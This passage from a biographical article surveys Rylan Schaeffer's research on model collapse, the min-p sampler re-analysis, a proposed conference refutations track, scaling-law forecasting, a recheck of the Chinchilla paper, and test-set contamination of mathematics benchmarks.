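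Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. When they had 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic ones improved the model, and the best number to add was around 1,024. With more real examples, synthetic data almost always made the model worse, and removing all of it sometimes helped more than doubling the real data did.

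### Eight meanings of collapse

By 2025 researchers were drawing opposite conclusions from the same graphs. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues had trained an image generator on a real dataset plus accumulating synthetic images. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They concluded that keeping the real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that keeping the real data prevents collapse.

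*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traced disagreements about model collapse to differing definitions. Schaeffer and his colleagues read 28 papers and found eight meanings of the term. Three concern a rise in the model's loss on real data: a catastrophic one, one of any size, or one without limit. Four concern what the model produces: its outputs lose all variety, whole categories vanish or merge, rare cases vanish, or it generates things that the real data would never contain. The eighth is a change in the scaling law, so that extra data improves the model less than it should.

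Two of these meanings can apply to the same example for different reasons. Repeatedly fitting bell curves makes the rare cases vanish and the expected error grow without limit, but the first doesn't cause the second. The shrinking spread adds only a bounded amount of error, and the drifting mean accounts for the rest. Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model repeatedly on its own output. Its perplexity, a measure of error, settled 12.5 to 50 percent above that of the first model, which isn't collapse if the word means that error rises without limit. They called it collapse because later models wrote text that the first would never have produced.

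Schaeffer and his co-authors also asked how long collapse would take. In a simple model where each round copies a random sample of D items from the round before, the expected time until only one kind of item remains is proportional to D times the entropy, or variety, of the original data. They estimated that, with the roughly one quadrillion tokens of text thought to be available, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse. Rare items disappear much sooner. An item that occurs once among the D has about a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the next round.

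They predicted no catastrophic or unlimited rise in loss, because laboratories keep their old data, add to it and filter it. But they expected models to lose some rare cases and categories, which could harm minority groups, and thought scaling laws might change.

### Harm when the real data remain

The critics' strongest argument comes from *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which showed that enlarging the training set can stop improving a model if even one example in a thousand is synthetic. It also found that larger models can make the problem worse, and that beyond a certain size they may reduce it but do not remove it. The proofs are for regression, and experiments with language models and image networks supported them.

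Ordinary linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose a fixed share p of the labels comes from slightly wrong weights. More data averages out the noise but not this error, so the estimate settles between the right weights and the wrong ones. The squared error levels off at p² times the squared distance between the two. If p is one in a thousand, that is a millionth of the squared distance. This remaining error may be too small to matter unless the synthetic data are very wrong or very plentiful.

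The two groups' results are compatible. In the regression theorem of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the tenth model has ten times as much data as the first, but its error is 55 percent higher. Ten times as much real data would have cut the error to less than a tenth of the first model's. The error is bounded, as Schaeffer and his co-authors say, but the added synthetic data increase it, as the critics would expect. Which result matters more depends on whether the concern is that models will become useless or that they will stop improving.

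In their 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues replied mainly to the claim that collapse persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks to almost nothing. They argued that when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data, the real share shrinks to nothing, yet the loss stays bounded. This rebuts a prediction of runaway error, but not the finding about scaling.

In a public comment in December 2024, Schaeffer accused the *Strong Model Collapse* team of intentionally leaving out contradictory work. By his account, the official handling the submission rejected it but was overruled, and the conference then gave the paper a Spotlight. Dohmatob publicly disputed the accusation, according to the peer-review forum CSPaper.

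Later work has supported both the narrow defence of synthetic data and the worry about it. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues pretrained language models on mixtures of real and synthetic text and found that performance fell as the synthetic share rose. *Context Collapse* (2026) accepts that carefully accumulating data can prevent catastrophe but still treats synthetic data as a problem for scaling. Checking synthetic data may help more than just keeping the old data. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented collapse in news summarisation and a mathematical task by using even imperfect verifiers to select the synthetic examples.

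### The re-analysis of min-p

Schaeffer regards refutation as a way to make progress. In his 2024 interview with Imbue, he gave the example of the Michelson–Morley experiment. Physicists in the late 1800s believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested the theory's prediction and found it was wrong. Schaeffer credited this result with opening the way for Einstein's relativity.

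In June 2025 he applied this approach to a much smaller claim. A sampler picks each next token using a language model's probabilities. Basic sampling, the simplest method, adjusts these probabilities by a setting called temperature, then draws a token at random according to them. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, which makes the text more varied but less coherent. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability. Min-p sampling discards every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 5 percent when the top token has a probability of 50 percent, and 1 percent when it has a probability of 10 percent. Min-p therefore keeps more tokens when the model gives no token a high probability.

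Minh Nguyen and colleagues introduced the min-p sampler in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), reporting that it produced better and more varied text than other samplers. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch rechecked the paper's evidence and concluded that it did not support this claim.

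Schaeffer and his co-authors began with the human ratings. The original paper had left out the scores for basic sampling, a third of the total. It had also pooled all the conditions, including one with a poor setting for top-p, into one statistical test. They ran 12 separate tests on the condition meant to produce varied text. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

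This shows that the evidence was weak, but the data would still fit a small advantage for min-p. In their own table, min-p has the higher average score in all 12 comparisons, although the comparisons are not independent because the same people rated every sampler.

The benchmark evidence against the claim is stronger. In one evaluation, Nguyen's team had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for basic sampling, which gave min-p more chances of a lucky high score. Schaeffer and his co-authors tried equal numbers of settings for each sampler on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and min-p's best scores were about level with the others. Nguyen's team objected that most of the models needed a different prompt format. A rerun with that format gave nearly the same result, with min-p ahead on 2 of 12 models.

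According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues also responded by adding the missing ratings to a table and withdrawing a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, which they had based on a GitHub search for the term. They ran a new human study with different settings, longer reading time and a new rating guide. In that study min-p did better than the other samplers mainly at high temperatures, where every sampler scored worse than at ordinary ones. Schaeffer and his co-authors allowed that min-p might still help someone who wants high-temperature text, and said that new evidence could change their conclusion.

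### A track for refutations

They released the re-analysis as an example of the work they wanted conferences to publish. In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), Schaeffer and 13 co-authors, including Kazdan, Gerstgrasser, Miranda, Donoho and Koyejo, proposed a separate, peer-reviewed section for work that challenges earlier papers.

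Their main reason was that machine-learning conferences, unlike journals, have no standing editors who can correct or retract a paper. Reviewers have only a few weeks to find mistakes, and NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. Critics often turn to blogs and social media, where nobody reviews their arguments and a large following can matter more than evidence. Some don't publish at all. One researcher found that a new training algorithm had looked good only because it was compared with a badly tuned rival. He reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it.

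They chose the word "refutations" over "reproducibility" because a repeatable result can still be given a misleading interpretation, and they cited the grid-cell networks and model collapse as examples. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, constructive and about something important, and the conference would link it to the original paper. The proposal was modeled on the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021, when it decided its ordinary reviewing standards did not suit such work.

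One objection is that conferences already accept good critiques. NeurIPS gave Schaeffer's own mirage paper one of its highest awards, which supports this objection. He and his co-authors replied that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper being criticized or have ties to it, but admitted that much of their evidence was anecdotal. The case for linking corrections to the original papers is stronger, because acceptance in the main track does not create those links.

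A special track could also attract petty or hostile submissions, and refutations can be wrong. The 14 authors cited researchers who attacked a defence for image classifiers, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. They suggested strict standards, several rounds of review and a formal role for the researchers being criticised. The min-p paper might have benefited from this process, since Nguyen and colleagues could have pointed to the 12 averages in their favour.

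## Research on evaluation and scaling, 2024 to 2026

Schaeffer said in 2023 that people should be able to see AGI coming, but that would require forecasts that nobody could yet make. Laboratories could forecast a large model's pretraining loss, but often not its benchmark scores, even on multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the step between loss and score at which predictability is lost.

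### From log-likelihood to a multiple-choice score

To score a model on a multiple-choice question, researchers usually calculate the probability it gives to each option as a continuation of the question. They start with the log-likelihood of the correct option, which is the logarithm of the probability of that option's text. This is the same kind of quantity as the pretraining loss, with the opposite sign, and it improves steadily with scale. Its exponential is the option's probability.

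The model also assigns probability to every other text it could produce, so the answer options together may account for only a small part of the total. Researchers therefore divide the correct option's probability by the sum for all the options to get its share. Accuracy and the Brier score both depend on these shares, though accuracy depends only on whether the correct option has the largest one.

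Suppose that a larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that a smaller one does, but gives one wrong option six times as much:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability of one wrong option | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Log-likelihood of the right answer | −2.30 | −1.61 |
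| Right answer's share | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

Extrapolating the log-likelihood of the right answer would have correctly forecast an improvement, yet the larger model gets the question wrong. To forecast accuracy, researchers also have to predict the probability the model assigns to each wrong option.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters using five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' scores and their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when they used the log-likelihood, but for only 40 percent when they used the right answer's share. The Brier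 score gave about the same result as the share, and accuracy gave a lower one. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

This qualifies the mirage paper's case for the Brier score, because the wrong answer options weaken the link with scale before the score is calculated.

Averaging over many questions does not cancel the effect, because accuracy depends on which option has the highest probability. Samir Gadre and colleagues found, however, that an average over dozens of benchmarks can be easier to predict than single tasks. Schaeffer and his co-authors suggested fitting a separate scaling law to each wrong option of each question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which gives some hope for this approach. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer's team did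 not attempt such a forecast, so they did not show how well prediction would work once this obstacle was removed.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) suggests that other obstacles remain, including tuning difficulties that build up over several stages of training. Lourie had earlier found that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably.

### Why repeated attempts give a power law

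Many newer benchmarks require a model to write out a solution, and researchers often let it try several times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In "Large Language Monkeys" (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of pass@k falls as a power law, in proportion to 1/k^b for some constant b. When the model solves most problems, this quantity is almost equal to the share it fails to solve.

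Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this puzzling, because failure on a single problem should fall exponentially, much faster than a power law. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, that is 35 percent after 10 attempts and 0.003 percent after 100. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, an oral presentation at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, they tested this on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They used the Pythia models, an open family from the research group EleutherAI. Failure fell exponentially on each problem, while the average over all of them followed a power law.

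The hardest problems account for the difference. Suppose that the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

The failure rate is 10 percent after 9 attempts, 1 percent after 99 and 0.1 percent after 999. After 999 attempts, over 99 percent of the remaining failure comes from problems with p below 0.005. The failure rate on each of these problems still falls exponentially with more attempts, but p is so low that the decline takes hundreds of attempts to show.

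More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate after k attempts falls as 1/k^b if the density of problems with a single-attempt success rate p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The converse also holds under mild conditions. An even spread of problems near p = 0 gives b = 1. If very hard problems are common enough that b = 1/2, cutting the failure rate tenfold takes a hundred times as many attempts.

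On a real benchmark, the power law can hold only over a limited range. With enough attempts, the hardest of the 128 problems that the model can solve determines how fast the failure rate falls. If any problem had p = 0, the failure rate could never reach zero. The theorem also does not explain why benchmarks have the required spread of difficulty. Schaeffer and his co-authors guessed that designers avoid making all the problems too easy or too hard, and that researchers are more likely to study a pattern as neat as a power law.

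The result gave them a new way to forecast pass@k. The usual method measures success at several values of k and extends the line through them. They instead estimated the distribution of p, including a count of the problems the model never solved in the sample, and calculated pass@k from it. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their method had about a tenth of the usual error, or matched the usual method with 100 to 10,000 times less computing. On the real mathematics data, the two methods agreed when both used all the samples. This supports the new method but does not test the savings in computing. Kazdan, Schaeffer and others continued this work in an October 2025 paper on efficient pass@k prediction.

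### Forecasting written solutions

Attempts are only one way to spend computing power. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, asked how pass@k improves with pretraining. The paper was accepted at ICLR 2026. They used eight Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including versions saved during training, and tested them on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, with k as high as 10,000. For a training compute of C, they fitted

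−log(pass@k) = E + C₀/C^α

where E is the part that no amount of extra compute removes. All three constants depend on k. On GSM8K, E fell from about 2 for a single attempt to almost zero by 100 attempts, and α rose from 0.12 to 0.38 at 10,000. More attempts therefore make extra pretraining pay off faster.

Taken literally, an E of 2 means that a model's single-attempt score can never exceed e⁻², or about 14 percent, however much compute is used to train it. Models trained on better data have long since exceeded that score. The constants describe the Pythia model family, and the researchers acknowledged that relying on one family was their main limitation. They chose Pythia because it was the only public family with enough saved versions and known amounts of training data.

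They compared this compute law with two alternatives, one that treats parameters and training tokens separately and one that uses the probability a model gives to the worked answers supplied with the benchmark. They tested all three by predicting the largest model's results from those of models trained with less compute. On GSM8K, the compute law gave useful forecasts once the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute, and separating parameters from tokens did not help much.

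The reference-solution law looked more promising because its fitted constants hardly changed even when the fit used only models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, however, its exponent was stable over only about a 100-fold range of compute. Its forecasts were no more accurate overall, since they were slightly better for small k and slightly worse for large k. Using the law for a model that does not exist yet also requires forecasting the probability that the model will give to the reference solutions. That may be easier than forecasting its score, since log-likelihoods scale more predictably, but it adds another source of error.

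In late 2026 another Stanford group found a different use for reference solutions. Small models often score zero on a hard benchmark, which leaves no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models varying amounts of help, for example by showing them part of the solution or letting a stronger model influence their choice of tokens. They fitted one law to model size and amount of help, then set the help to zero. Using models with at most a thousandth of a target model's compute, they predicted the target's GSM8K accuracy of 25.9 percent to within 3 percentage points, whereas an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder benchmarks, their median error was 4.3 points, against 21 for the ordinary method. They tested their method over a shorter range than the 100,000-fold range over which the reference-solution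 law was stable, but their results are stronger evidence of successful forecasting because they measured errors in the score itself.

### Rechecking Chinchilla

Laboratories also use scaling laws to decide how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. Their main guide has been the "Chinchilla" paper of 2022, in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models. They fitted the loss to

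L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. From this came a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Other researchers later questioned the paper's wide margins of error and inconsistent estimates.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues used a standard formula to calculate the parameter counts of 50 Chinchilla models from their published dimensions. None of the results matched the published counts, and the difference averaged 7.4 percent and reached 15.2 percent. Changing a 4 to a 5 in the formula for the attention layers reproduced 44 of the 50 published counts. The researchers refitted the scaling law with the published counts and with those from each version of the formula, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. The ratio was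 slightly more constant across compute budgets with the standard formula, although the uncertainty was too large to be sure.

They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the recommended ratio but kept it constant across budgets. Adding the same number to every count changed the results more, because 40 million extra parameters nearly double the smallest model but make almost no difference to one with 16 billion. As the added number went from about minus 40 million to plus 40 million, the fitted α rose from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to depend on the budget. Stretching or compressing the differences between model sizes had a similar effect.

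Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla. Their results support a narrower claim, that the rule holds despite the errors its published tables may contain. Researchers do make additive errors in practice, because they disagree about whether to count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. Pearce and Song had reported in 2024 that including them raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. All the refits used Chinchilla's own training runs, so they cannot show whether 20 tokens per parameter is the right ratio for other data or model designs.

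Two studies from 2026 support parts of the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues counted the parameters of small models in six ways and obtained a reasonable scaling law each time. Hyperparameters mattered far more, as the team could not fit a reliable law with 4 or 16 hyperparameter combinations per model size and needed 256 for an accurate one.

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, warned against using the 20-to-1 rule to design scaling-law experiments. If every model in a study has the same ratio, the two terms of the law shrink together, and the fit cannot separate the effect of size from that of data. In experiments with small models, fits from studies that varied the ratio more freely predicted new results better in 97.3 percent of comparisons. Chinchilla's own runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, easily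 passed their test. They noted that Schaeffer's compute and reference-solution laws avoid the problem by not separating the two effects.

### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark score can also mislead when the benchmark's questions or answers appear in the training data, a problem called test-set contamination. Schaeffer satirized this in 2023 in "Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need", a paper about getting perfect scores by training on the tests. In 2024 he co-authored a study, led by Minhao Jiang, that deliberately contaminated pretraining data. It won a best paper award at an ICLR workshop.

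Most experiments on test set contamination had used multiple-choice or classification tests. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied a test that requires written solutions. They pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems. Scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models up to 10 copies, but jumped at around 100 copies, which is about 2 percent of the training text for the largest model.

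The models had memorised the solutions without learning mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell to almost zero at every reported level of contamination.

Their most dramatic claim is that including even one copy of the test set in the training data can be worth more than an infinite amount of compute. They fitted a scaling law to the uncontaminated models and estimated that, even with unlimited compute, the loss on the test set would not fall below 3.594. Almost every model trained with one or more copies had a lower loss. However, the estimate extrapolates from very small models. A loss of 3.594 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3 percent for each correct token, and larger models predict mathematical text much better than that without needing the answers.

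They also thought the result might contradict work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who had called verbatim memorisation from a single exposure an illusion. But one copy lowered the loss without noticeably raising the scores, so the result does not show that the models could reproduce a solution after seeing it once.

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a written solution requires a model relying on memory to reproduce a long sequence of tokens correctly. As with exact-match scores, the probabilities multiply. At 99 percent accuracy per token, a model would complete a 100-token solution 37 percent of the time and a 400-token one 2 percent of the time. Sampling at a higher temperature makes errors more likely. With 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45 percent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100 percent on those of 400. With enough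 copies and a low temperature, the model assigned such high probability to the later tokens that length hardly mattered.

Schaeffer and colleagues called high temperature a "truth serum" for this reason, but it is imperfect because it also halved the scores of models with little or no contamination. Their models were too small to solve many of the problems without memorising the answers, so the experiment cannot show how well the method would detect a capable model that had also memorised some answers.

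Further training on fresh text diluted the contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate set of training problems lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set but raised it for those that had seen more, apparently because they forgot the memorised solutions. A higher test loss after fine-tuning can therefore mean that a model has lost the advantage it gained from contamination.

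During the study, the researchers also discovered that the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, marked only about 70 percent of MATH's reference solutions as correct. They worked with its developers to fix the error and warned that some mathematics scores calculated before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

### Meta, Google and Stanford

During his doctorate Schaeffer also interned at Meta, where he worked with the team behind the Llama models. He co-wrote a June 2024 paper, led by Lovish Madaan, on how much benchmark scores vary, which matters when judging whether a small gap between two models is meaningful. He was lead author of a February 2025 paper on using benchmark results to predict how people rate language models. He also interned at Google, where he worked on Gemini, and he is one of many co-authors of the 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5. He has also co-written several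 studies of how robust models' safeguards are.

An undated page from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, Koyejo's lab, describes him as a fourth-year doctoral student, which fits the 2024–25 academic year. The contamination study, first released in January 2026, lists him in Stanford's computer science department.
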